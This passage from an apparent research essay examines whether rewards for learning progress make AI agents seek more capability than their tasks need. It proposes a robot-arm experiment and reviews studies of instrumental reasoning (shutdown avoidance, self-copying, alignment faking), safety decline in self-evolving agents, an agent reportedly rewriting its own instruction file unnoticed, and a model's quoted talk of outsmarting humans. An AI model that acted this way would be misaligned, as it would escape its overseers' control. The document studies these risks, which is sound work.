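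Developers of frontier systems can also supply fresh data and stronger checkers, so the round at which a small model peaks in a closed loop is weak evidence of when a frontier system would peak. The weakness of difficulty rewards is more likely to apply to frontier systems, because it does not depend on model size. A more capable proposer might even be better at finding problems that are difficult but pointless.

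### Growth can stop while the incentive remains

A system that has stopped improving may still have an incentive to improve. When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the proposer kept finding theorems of the difficulty it was rewarded for, even after these had largely stopped helping the solver. The run with CISPO was the only one in which the proposer also stopped getting rewards.

The distinction also applies to learning progress. A robot arm stuck at a competence of 0.6 on its only target earns no reward for learning progress, but it would earn another 0.4 if a better motor let it master the target. If the arm could plan that far ahead, it would have a reason to obtain the motor. An arm that has already mastered every goal in a bounded goal space has no more of this reward to earn.

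For a language model, the equivalent of the motor might be outside data or more computing power. The researchers controlled both in these experiments, so the results cannot show whether a model would seek them. They also controlled when training ended. Wang and colleagues' stopping rule keeps a solver from getting worse but does not change the proposer's reward, so a proposer that resumed training would have the same incentive as before.

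## Human mastery motivation and its biological function

People have practised things they have no need to be good at for far longer than self-play systems have existed. Natural selection presumably produced the motive to do this, so it may be an example of a drive to improve that first served some other purpose. Its relevance to machines depends on whether it resembles their rewards and whether it persists when it no longer serves that purpose.

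### From having an effect to getting better

White (1959), in *Motivation reconsidered*, called the motive *effectance*, an urge to have an effect on one's surroundings. A baby who shakes a rattle can enjoy causing the noise even if she didn't mean to. White thought the interest would fade once a situation offered no new possibilities.

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan built on White's idea in *self-determination theory*, one of the most widely used theories of human motivation. Deci and Ryan (2000) count competence as one of three basic psychological needs, along with autonomy (acting by one's own choice) and relatedness (connection to other people). By competence they mean feeling effective, not a success rate.

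*Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* matches each of its four senses of competence with a reward from reinforcement learning. The last column compares these with the two main rewards for competence.

| Sense of competence | Example of a matching reward | Resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Having an effect | Reward for changes the agent causes, less each time | Neither |
| Using a skill | DIAYN's reward for recognisable skills | Neither |
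| Performing well | RIG's reward for being close to a goal | Competence reward |
| Growing in ability | Learning progress | Learning progress |

The match is loose in places. For example, learning progress can also help an agent find a task of suitable difficulty or a suitable occasion to use a skill. Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2026) list three senses and leave out skill use, which an earlier version of their analysis included.

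The reward for having an effect comes from a method called RIDE:

reward = (size of the change) / √N

where N is the number of times the agent has been in the resulting state. If switching on a light is a change of size 1, the first time earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The total has no upper limit, unlike signed learning progress on a single goal, but it grows ever more slowly. If each press of the switch cost 0.1, the agent would gain nothing from continuing after the hundredth, which is roughly how White expected interest to fade.

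Self-determination theory also holds that people seek challenges suited to their abilities. A need only to perform well is hard to reconcile with this, because easy tasks would satisfy it, just as an easy target satisfies an arm rewarded for competence. Deci and Ryan wrote in 1985 that people soon get bored when they merely repeat a skill. This boredom fits a need for growth or new effects better.

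Yet psychologists rarely measure growth. Deterding and colleagues examined the 16 items in three common questionnaires, and only one, about whether people have recently learned interesting new skills, measures growth. Most of the others are about doing things well. Much of the evidence that people benefit from feeling competent is therefore about something closer to a competence reward than to learning progress.

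### Whether people follow learning progress

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) let 382 adults choose what to learn in an online game. Players guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked and immediately found out whether they were right. In the easiest of the four monster families, one visible feature determined which food a monster liked. The second family also had an irrelevant feature, and the third required players to combine two features. The fourth family's preferences were random, so no one could learn them.

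Players made 15 compulsory guesses on each family, then 250 more on any families they liked, for a flat payment of one dollar. The researchers told 196 players to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. They gave the other 186 no learning goal.

| | Told to learn | No goal given |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the easiest family | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Time on the random family | 36.9% | 23.4% |
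| Mastered all three learnable families | 45% | 28% |

The last row comes from the numbers of players, 88 of 196 and 52 of 186. (The percentages in the paper's text differ, apparently because they count only players who mastered exactly two families.) More than a quarter of the players without a goal therefore learned everything they could. But they had to make 250 guesses anyway, so the experiment shows what people like to practise but doesn't measure what they would give up to practise it.

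To explain the choices, Ten and colleagues gave each family a value:

value = w₁ × (recent success rate) + w₂ × (recent change in success rate)

They fitted the two weights to each player and compared this full model with random choice and with models that used only one of the terms. They measured fit with AIC, which penalises extra parameters; lower scores are better. The full model averaged 492, against 693 for random choice. It fitted best for 71% of the players told to learn and 74% of the others, and beat each player's next-best model by about 22 points on average.

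In terms of probability, the full model typically assigned about 0.38 to the choice a player actually made, compared with roughly 0.36 for the next-best model and 0.25 for random choice. Adding the second term therefore improved predictions consistently but only slightly.

The weight on progress also varied widely between players, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both groups on a scale from −1 to 1. It averaged 0.08 for players without a goal and 0.06 for those told to learn. Many players must therefore have had negative weights, meaning they tended to leave a family when they were improving at it. Although the experiment is good evidence that people notice their progress, it is weak evidence that most of them seek it.

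Among players guided mainly by progress, 64% mastered all three learnable monster families, compared with 35% of those guided mainly by a preference for low success rates. The second group spent more time on the random monsters. The researchers did not assign these strategies, so other differences between the players may explain the gap.

Studies with other tasks also found an effect of progress. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues) found that people were more likely to stay in an environment while they were learning more from it. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 children guessed where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game. They chose activities that were newer to them and offered more progress.

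It isn't clear whether people follow absolute or signed learning progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for the absolute version and call for experiments to distinguish the two. A pianist whose playing had become rusty would feel drawn back to the piano under the absolute version, but put off by the decline under the signed one.

### Progress that does not yet show

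Someone trying combinations on a lock makes no measurable learning progress until it opens, although every failure rules out a combination. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, call this hidden improvement *latent learning progress*. They tested the idea with 175 university students, who played alchemists and chose which of six potions to attempt over 144 rounds. Each potion required two or four ingredients in the right order.

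For a potion that the player has not yet made, the model calculates

1 − (orders tried) / (possible orders)

and the value drops to 0 once the player succeeds. A four-ingredient potion had 24 possible orders. After 18 different failures, the player's ordinary learning progress is still 0, but this value has fallen from 1 to 0.25, so the player is close to the answer.

Molinaro and colleagues compared five models and estimated the share of students each one described. A model based on success rate and latent progress described 63%. A version that also included whether potions shared parts of their recipes described another 22%. The model based on success rate and ordinary learning progress described only 12%. Most students favoured potions they could not yet make but were close to solving.

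The researchers gave the game fixed recipes and a short list of possible orders to separate the two kinds of progress. A violinist has no such list, so latent progress may be much harder to judge in ordinary practice. Where people can judge it, it could keep them going through long periods of failure, when ordinary learning progress gives them nothing to follow. The agent in Little-Zoo had this problem before it could grow any animals.

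Eight students behaved more like agents with a competence reward. They kept making the few potions they had already mastered and succeeded in 67% of their attempts, but scored only 46% in a final test on every potion.

### The argument that the drive outruns its function

People gave up little in these experiments, but the argument that the drive has outlasted its function concerns practice that harms people. According to this argument, selection favoured animals that liked getting better at things because skill helped them survive and reproduce. This liking did not depend on whether a skill was useful, so people now master chess or video games even when doing so harms their health, work or families. If this is right, a reward for improvement might similarly lead a machine to keep practising after practice stops serving the reward's purpose.

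Natural selection could produce a motive to master skills. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues treat evolution as pressure to find good reward functions, judged by evolutionary success across many environments. The best reward function by this measure need not reward survival directly. If animals that enjoy practice leave more offspring than those that enjoy only food, selection will favour the enjoyment of practice.

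Animals will work to satisfy their curiosity, and play can get them killed. *Stimulation Drives*, an encyclopedia article, describes isolated monkeys that repeatedly chose a lever that let them hear 12 seconds of sounds from their colony over one that did nothing. The biologist Robert Harcourt watched sea lions kill 26 young fur seals in Peru, and 22 of the pups were playing in the water at the time, although pups spent only about 6% of their time playing. Natural selection would probably have eliminated such dangerous behavior if it had no benefit, but that benefit may not be skill. Lynda Sharpe found that young wild meerkats that play-fought more often were no more likely to win real fights later.

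The evidence is better that the motive works as an end in itself. According to *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, information can activate the brain's dopamine reward circuits without any external reward. The four-year-olds were also unlikely to be motivated by future careers. However, saying that mastery "became" an end in itself is misleading because it implies that people once valued it for the sake of survival, when an animal never needed to know the motive's function to act on it.

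The downsides of mastery motivation are harder to establish. The psychologist Robert Vallerand and his colleagues distinguish *harmonious passion*, in which people freely choose an activity they love, from *obsessive passion*, in which they feel an inner pressure to do it. In one of their studies, some cyclists kept riding through the Quebec winter, when the roads were dangerous. Six months earlier, they had reported more obsessive passion than those who stopped, but similar levels of harmonious passion.

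This is evidence that people persist despite some risk, but not necessarily that they do so for mastery. In Vallerand's account, obsessive passion often develops when self-esteem or social acceptance depends on the activity. A cyclist may keep riding for fear of losing that identity, and can ride all winter without improving.

Gaming disorder is similarly ambiguous. The World Health Organization defines it as gaming that a person cannot control, puts ahead of other activities, and continues despite harm, normally for at least a year. Games let players improve, but they also offer company, unpredictable prizes and an escape from problems. A reward for competence explains why a player would repeat an easy level for hours better than a reward for learning progress does. To show that a drive for mastery was responsible, researchers would have to find that players lost interest once they stopped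 improving.

Harm to a person also differs from failure of a biological function. Clinicians diagnose gaming disorder by the damage to someone's life, not by the number of surviving children. An unhappy chess master with six children may be a success by the standard of natural selection, even though a very happy one with no children has lost nothing that she cares about.

### Status, practice and rare failures

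One objection is that mastery still serves its old function by earning status. A chess champion gains admiration, money and perhaps a partner. But most players never become champions, and some people enjoy solving puzzles in private. Players in Ten and colleagues' game had no audience and earned the same dollar whatever they learned. Still, a motive that evolved because it earned status might operate without an audience, just as people enjoy sweet food when they don't need the energy.

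Practice may also prepare people for needs they can't yet predict, as it did for the imagined robot that learned 50 skills in advance. This argument is strongest for children, who have most of their lives ahead of them and do not yet know which skills they will need. It is weaker for a middle-aged chess player's ten-thousandth hour of practice, unless what she learns is useful outside chess.

The third objection is that harmful cases are rare. Estimates of how common gaming disorder is vary widely with the way it is measured, but most are a few per cent of people. A motive can serve its function on average even if it harms some of those who have it. As a made-up example, if a hundred people each gained 5 units from their love of getting better, and three of them each lost 50 by taking it too far, the group would still be 350 units ahead, so selection would keep the motive.

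These objections do not rule out the narrower claim that a taste for improvement can lead some people to acquire more skill than they need for any outside purpose. It has not been proven that this happens to most people, or that it lowers reproductive success overall.

### What holds the human drive in check

Boredom is a built-in limit on the drive for mastery. Once people stop improving at an activity or finding new possibilities in it, it becomes less attractive, much as a reward for signed learning progress falls to zero on a mastered goal. But bored people move on to learning something else, and in games and sports they can usually find stronger opponents.

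*More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) reports that the effort people expected to need did not affect their curiosity. If the same is true of mastery, effort and fatigue may stop people from practising without making them want mastery any less.

Competing needs may matter more. According to Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019), the psychologist Robert Woodworth suggested decades before White's paper that drives such as hunger often interrupt exploration instead of causing it. A person who practises all day also misses meals, sleep and time with friends, and the loss grows with each extra hour.

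This changes the earlier model of the stopping point, in which an agent with a final reward of 1 per unit of capability never stopped because each unit cost only 1. If the next unit instead costs 1 + 0.2c, where c is the agent's current capability, a purely instrumental agent stops at about 1.97. An agent with a final reward of 1 per unit stops at about 2.86, and one with a reward of 2 stops at about 5.26. Rising costs therefore make even a strongly motivated agent stop eventually, although it still acquires surplus capability.

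### How far the comparison with trained agents holds

The comparison between people and trained agents works best if evolution corresponds to an engineer's choice of reward function and a lifetime of learning corresponds to training. People then resemble an agent with a built-in reward for improvement. Their behaviour gives some reason to expect that such a reward can produce a drive that continues when it no longer serves the designer's purpose.

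The evolutionary explanation for people's drive to improve gives much less reason to expect the same drive in an agent rewarded only for its assigned tasks. Such an agent might still learn a goal of its own, but evolution shaped the human reward system itself over many generations. The experiments on learning progress don't show whether such an agent would develop the drive, because they measure which activities people choose, not how people came to like improvement.

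Boredom, fatigue and competing needs limit the human drive, and a machine may also lack these limits. Signed learning progress provides a counterpart to boredom, but a proposer rewarded for difficulty can keep earning reward after the solver has stopped improving. A robot arm doesn't get tired, and it has competing needs only if its designers include them in the reward.

Engineers have some advantages over evolution. They can change a reward function in an afternoon or stop training altogether. A policy with frozen weights loses most of its opportunity to improve, whereas people keep learning throughout their lives. But excessive practice harms only a minority of people because people differ, while a fault in the motives of a network copied onto thousands of machines would be present in every copy.

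## Testing whether agents seek more capability than their tasks need

To test whether an agent seeks more capability than its task requires, researchers have to see whether it still practises when it must give something up to do so. Ten and colleagues' monster game did not measure what players would give up. Most studies of AI systems measure other things, such as what a model writes about a fictional situation or how often it refuses harmful requests.

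### Four behaviours, from weakest to strongest evidence

Some behaviours are harder than others to explain without a drive to improve. From weakest evidence to strongest, an agent might:

1. gain skills it never uses
2. practise when it could be doing paid work
3. acquire resources in order to learn
4. change its own training or code

Unused skills are weak evidence because almost any training produces them, as when Absolute Zero's models got better at mathematics by practising on code.

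Giving up rewarded work to practise is better evidence of a drive to improve, because the choice lowers the agent's reward. Even so, a robot arm might make that choice out of habit, because it favours anything new, or because it expects a harder task later.

Acquiring resources in order to learn takes a plan with at least two steps. For example, a robot arm might trade some of its reward for extra memory, then use that memory to learn to pour. Memory is useful for many goals, so researchers would also have to check that the arm stops acquiring it when learning is impossible.

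An agent that changes its own training or code without being told to has found a way to improve that nobody offered it. The same behaviour is much weaker evidence of capability-seeking in an agent that was told to do it, like those in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

None of these behaviours shows whether improvement is a final or an instrumental goal, since an arm might buy memory to stack more cups. To tell which it is, researchers have to test the agent when it already has all the skill its tasks need.

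### A proposed experiment

The following experiment is a proposal with invented numbers. It uses simulated robot arms with networks like those in RL², which can still learn within a trial after engineers freeze their weights. The arms can therefore improve during the test without having their preferences retrained.

In training, each arm earns 1 for every cup it stacks. Between jobs it can practise other movements, such as pouring or turning a handle. In some simulated worlds, one of these movements later becomes part of the job, so every arm can learn that practice sometimes pays. Partway through training, the engineers make two copies of each arm:

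- The LP copy earns its job reward plus signed learning progress on the movements it practises.
- The control copy earns its job reward plus bonuses of the same average size, at times unrelated to its progress.

If the LP copy's return covers the whole trial, its training meets the four conditions for a learned drive. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, suggested a similar use of copies, which was to run a search for a while, split it into several runs with different random seeds, and see how far the runs diverge. The shared start helps to match the capability of the experiment's arms. The LP copy may still become more capable later, so researchers should compare only copies that stack equally well and learn new movements equally fast.

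The test has five steps:

1. Freeze the weights and switch off all the bonuses.
2. Let the arm work until its success rate stops rising.
3. Show it a signal that, throughout training, meant the job would not change again.
4. After each job, offer a practice session for a price, which comes out of the arm's pay. The arm can also rest for free.
5. Raise the price in stages from 0 to 1, with new movements to practise at each stage.

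If the bonuses stayed on, an arm that accepted a 0.1 reward deduction for a session that earned 0.2 for learning progress would only be collecting reward. Without new movements, the arm would run out of things to learn as the deduction rose, and researchers might mistake this for a response to the deduction.

The quantity to measure is

reward forgone = total paid for practice − extra job reward the practice produced

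Suppose an arm is offered 20 practice sessions at each of four levels of forgone job reward. It accepts 18 sessions that each require giving up 0.1, 12 at 0.2, 2 at 0.5 and none at 1. If the practice produced no extra job reward, the arm gave up 1.8 + 2.4 + 1 = 5.2, or about five stacked cups. The most reward an arm will give up for a session also shows how much it values skill. If a session raises its competence by 0.2 and it will give up at most 0.1 for that session, it values a full unit of competence at about 0.5. This value corresponds to the final reward b in the model of the stopping point.

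### Controls and predictions

Some offers should be for practice that helps with the job. An arm that turns these down may not have learned what the offers mean, so researchers could conclude little if it also turned down other practice.

Other offers should be for *sham practice*, in which the arm makes the same kinds of movement but, after every session, the simulator changes how the arm's joints respond, so nothing it learns carries over. An arm that aims to improve should stop accepting these sessions once it finds that they don't help, whereas one that practises out of habit would continue.

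| Hypothesis | Both pay for useful practice | Control pays for surplus practice | LP copy pays for surplus practice | LP copy keeps paying for sham practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drive to improve | No | No | No | No |
| Instrumental drive only | Yes | No | No | No |
| LP reward produces a habit | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LP reward produces a final drive | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Both kinds of training produce a final drive | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

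The last hypothesis is that practice which once served the job becomes a goal in itself, even without a reward for progress. But an arm that treats the signal about its job as unreliable might also keep practising, in case the signal is wrong. Researchers could test this by varying how reliable the signal is in training. If the arm practises less when the signal is more reliable, the second explanation is better.

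Another group could receive a competence reward for practice. These arms should prefer sessions on movements they have already mastered, so their choices would show whether rewarding practice also rewards improvement.

An LP copy might also buy a few sessions and then stop because the bonuses no longer arrive. This would suggest that the copies in that arm had been seeking the reward rather than the improvement.

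Each pair of copies counts as one observation, however many offers it receives, because arms from the same training run tend to share the chance effects of that run. If the difference in reward forgone had a standard deviation of 5 across pairs, 20 pairs would give a standard error of about 1.1, small enough to reliably detect an average difference of about 3.

Researchers could extend the experiment to the two strongest behaviours by letting the arm buy extra memory or the ability to change its own learning rate. They could also adapt it to language models by offering a choice between answering questions for reward and a real training session on problems the model sets itself. Timing this choice would be difficult because accuracy in Wang and colleagues' self-play runs levelled off only briefly before it fell. A model that chose training during the decline might only be trying to recover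 its task performance.

### Research on open-ended systems

The experiment tests a distinction that Ecoffet and colleagues drew for *open-ended search*, in which a program keeps producing new and varied results instead of working towards one specified result. They distinguish three things:

- the *ideal objective*, which is what the experimenter hopes for
- the *explicit incentives*, which are what the search selects for
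- the *agent incentives*, which are what the resulting agents pursue

In biological evolution, the explicit incentive is to survive and reproduce, and hunger is an agent incentive that once served it. For the LP copy, learning progress is an explicit incentive, and the test checks whether improvement has also become an agent incentive.

Ecoffet and colleagues do not assume that a gap between the two is always bad. They argue that much of what people value, such as justice and creativity, depends on people's ability to pursue more than reproduction. They propose experiments but do not run any. One would vary the conditions of a search widely and look for ways to steer its results. Another would try to find as many useful behaviours as possible without ever producing one from a forbidden list.

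Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, also argue from theory and reported cases. They adopt a definition that calls a system open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable. The products are novel if an observer who stopped learning today would find some later ones ever harder to predict, and learnable if an observer who kept studying them would predict better. Television noise is not learnable because studying it does not improve predictions.

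This definition covers what a system produces but not its motives, so a program that combined old designs in new ways could satisfy it without any tendency to improve itself. The definition does create a problem for safety tests, because a system that passes today may later produce something unlike anything in the test. A test for a drive to improve would have the same problem, so researchers would have to repeat it as the agent changed.

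Sheth and colleagues also pass on a report of the strongest of the four behaviours. An agent running on OpenClaw, a personal-assistant program, reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and nobody noticed the change for two weeks. However, OpenClaw users can install "Self-Evolve" add-ons that permit agents to edit such files. The account does not establish why this agent made the change or whether it gave up anything to do so.

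### Tests of instrumental goals in language models

InstrumentalEval is a set of 76 written scenarios that test whether language models reason in the ways the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. Another language model judges each answer. The six categories, none of which is self-improvement, are avoiding shutdown, hacking computer systems, making copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception.

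Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, 2026) gave the scenarios to 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think saved at different points in training. The model was trained first to imitate example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

| Point in training | Scenarios with instrumental reasoning | 95% interval |
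|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

About 13 of the 21 points of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The later fall is evidence against the idea that rewarding correct answers steadily increases instrumental reasoning. The paper's abstract and main text give different p-values for the drop from 25.0% to 11.8%, but a direct count supports the drop. Between those two versions, 13 scenarios stopped producing instrumental reasoning and 3 started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time.

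The peak is less certain because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at step 200, compared with 88% for the final model. Alparslan and colleagues also limited answers to 1,024 tokens. If later training made the model's reasoning longer, this limit may have cut off some answers before they reached a plan, which would lower the final score.

The wording of the prompt can matter more than the stage of training. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) compared two short additions to a prompt. One encouraged the model to finish its objective without interruption and keep control of the resources it needed, while the other required openness and obedience to human overrides. Qwen3-30B Instruct gave instrumental answers in 81.7% of cases with the first and 2.8% with the second. Hoscilowicz treats these scores as descriptions of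 the output and does not infer drives from them.

Neither study compares models trained with and without a reward for competence or learning progress. Testing whether such a reward makes models seek more capability than their tasks need would require adding a self-improvement category to the benchmark, using neutral prompts, and comparing two models that differ only in this reward. Even then, a model that writes about seeking more training might not give up anything to get it.

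The same applies to *system cards*, the reports developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. A high score for AI research shows that a model could help improve AI systems, not that it tends to seek improvement. A developer could measure that tendency by testing whether the model gives up progress on its assigned work to get further training.

### Safety decline in agents that improve themselves

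Several studies have found that AI systems become less safe as they improve themselves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested Absolute Zero models before and after self-play training. Every model's safety scores fell, and the decline was gradual in a 200-step run. Extra safety training raised one model's score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

These models were trained with a reward for setting problems of suitable difficulty, but comparing them before and after training cannot show that this reward caused the decline, because almost any further training might have done so. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which harmless fine-tuning also weakened a model's safety training. Zhao and colleagues have already trained a version of Absolute Zero without a reward for the proposer, which would be a good control.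 If its safety scores fell just as far, the proposer's reward would not be the cause.

Safety can also decline without any change to the weights. The first two rows of the table come from Shao and colleagues, and the third from *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), which tested models from three families.

| What changed | Harmful requests refused before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent built up a memory of past strategies | 99.4% | 54.4% |
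| A program optimised how a coding system combined its answers | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Models went through 500 steps of self-evolution | 96–99% | about 70–75% |

The coding agent's memory contained strategies from ordinary programming tasks, and its weights stayed fixed, so no competence reward was training it. When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories only as references, its refusal rate rose to 66.9%. This suggests the agent had been copying old strategies too readily. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses a similar design, in which agents with fixed weights gain experience on harmless tasks and then receive harmful instructions.

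SEABench, a set of 48 sequences of personal-assistant tasks, comes closest to isolating a cause. In each sequence, an agent first does ordinary tasks and can rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools. It then takes the same safety tests as an otherwise identical agent that could not change itself. For example, an agent might learn from one task to give fuller answers, and later reveal access details that the recipient doesn't need.

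Researchers can trace a failure to an earlier change by comparing the changed agent with its twin. But they revised each test up to five times to find versions in which the changed agent failed and its twin did not, so the results show that these failures can happen, not how often they happen in normal use. The agents also had a built-in procedure for reflecting on feedback and updating themselves, so SEABench tests the effects of self-modification but not whether agents seek it out.

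None of these studies isolates a competence reward as the cause of a drive to improve. Most of them also measure something other than capability-seeking, such as whether a model stops refusing harmful requests. A model may stop refusing because it has forgotten when to refuse, or because it follows instructions more readily, without seeking any new capability.

### Absolute Zero's "uh-oh moment"

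One widely noticed piece of evidence is what a model wrote about its aims. When Zhao and colleagues applied Absolute Zero to Llama-3.1-8B, the model occasionally produced outputs that worried them. In one they printed, from step 132, the model was planning a programming puzzle. It wrote that the function should be "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" and that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and asked for further research.

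The proposer's instructions explain much of the wording. They called for a puzzle that demanded deep reasoning, described the exercise as an I.Q. test in which a "test subject" would have to solve the puzzle, and listed difficulty among the judging criteria. A model restating this assignment in a dramatic style could easily write about outsmarting people and machines. Llama could also have picked up such phrases from human writing before self-play began.

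The example is also one of many outputs. Absolute Zero trains on 64 proposals for each of three kinds of problem at every step, so the model would have written about 25,000 by step 132. If the original Llama model wrote something similar once in 5,000 attempts, we would expect about five cases by then even if training had no effect.

As a control, researchers could give the same instructions to the original model and to a copy in which only the solver had been trained, then count such statements in several thousand outputs from each. They could then repeat the comparison with instructions that leave out the test subject and the I.Q. test. If, with both sets of instructions, the statements became more common only when the proposer earned a reward, the reward would be a plausible cause.

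Talk of outsmarting others is only evidence about what the model writes. A reward for difficulty could encourage such talk without producing any drive to become more capable. In the printed example, the model sets a hard puzzle, as instructed. It doesn't request more training, acquire resources or try to change its code.
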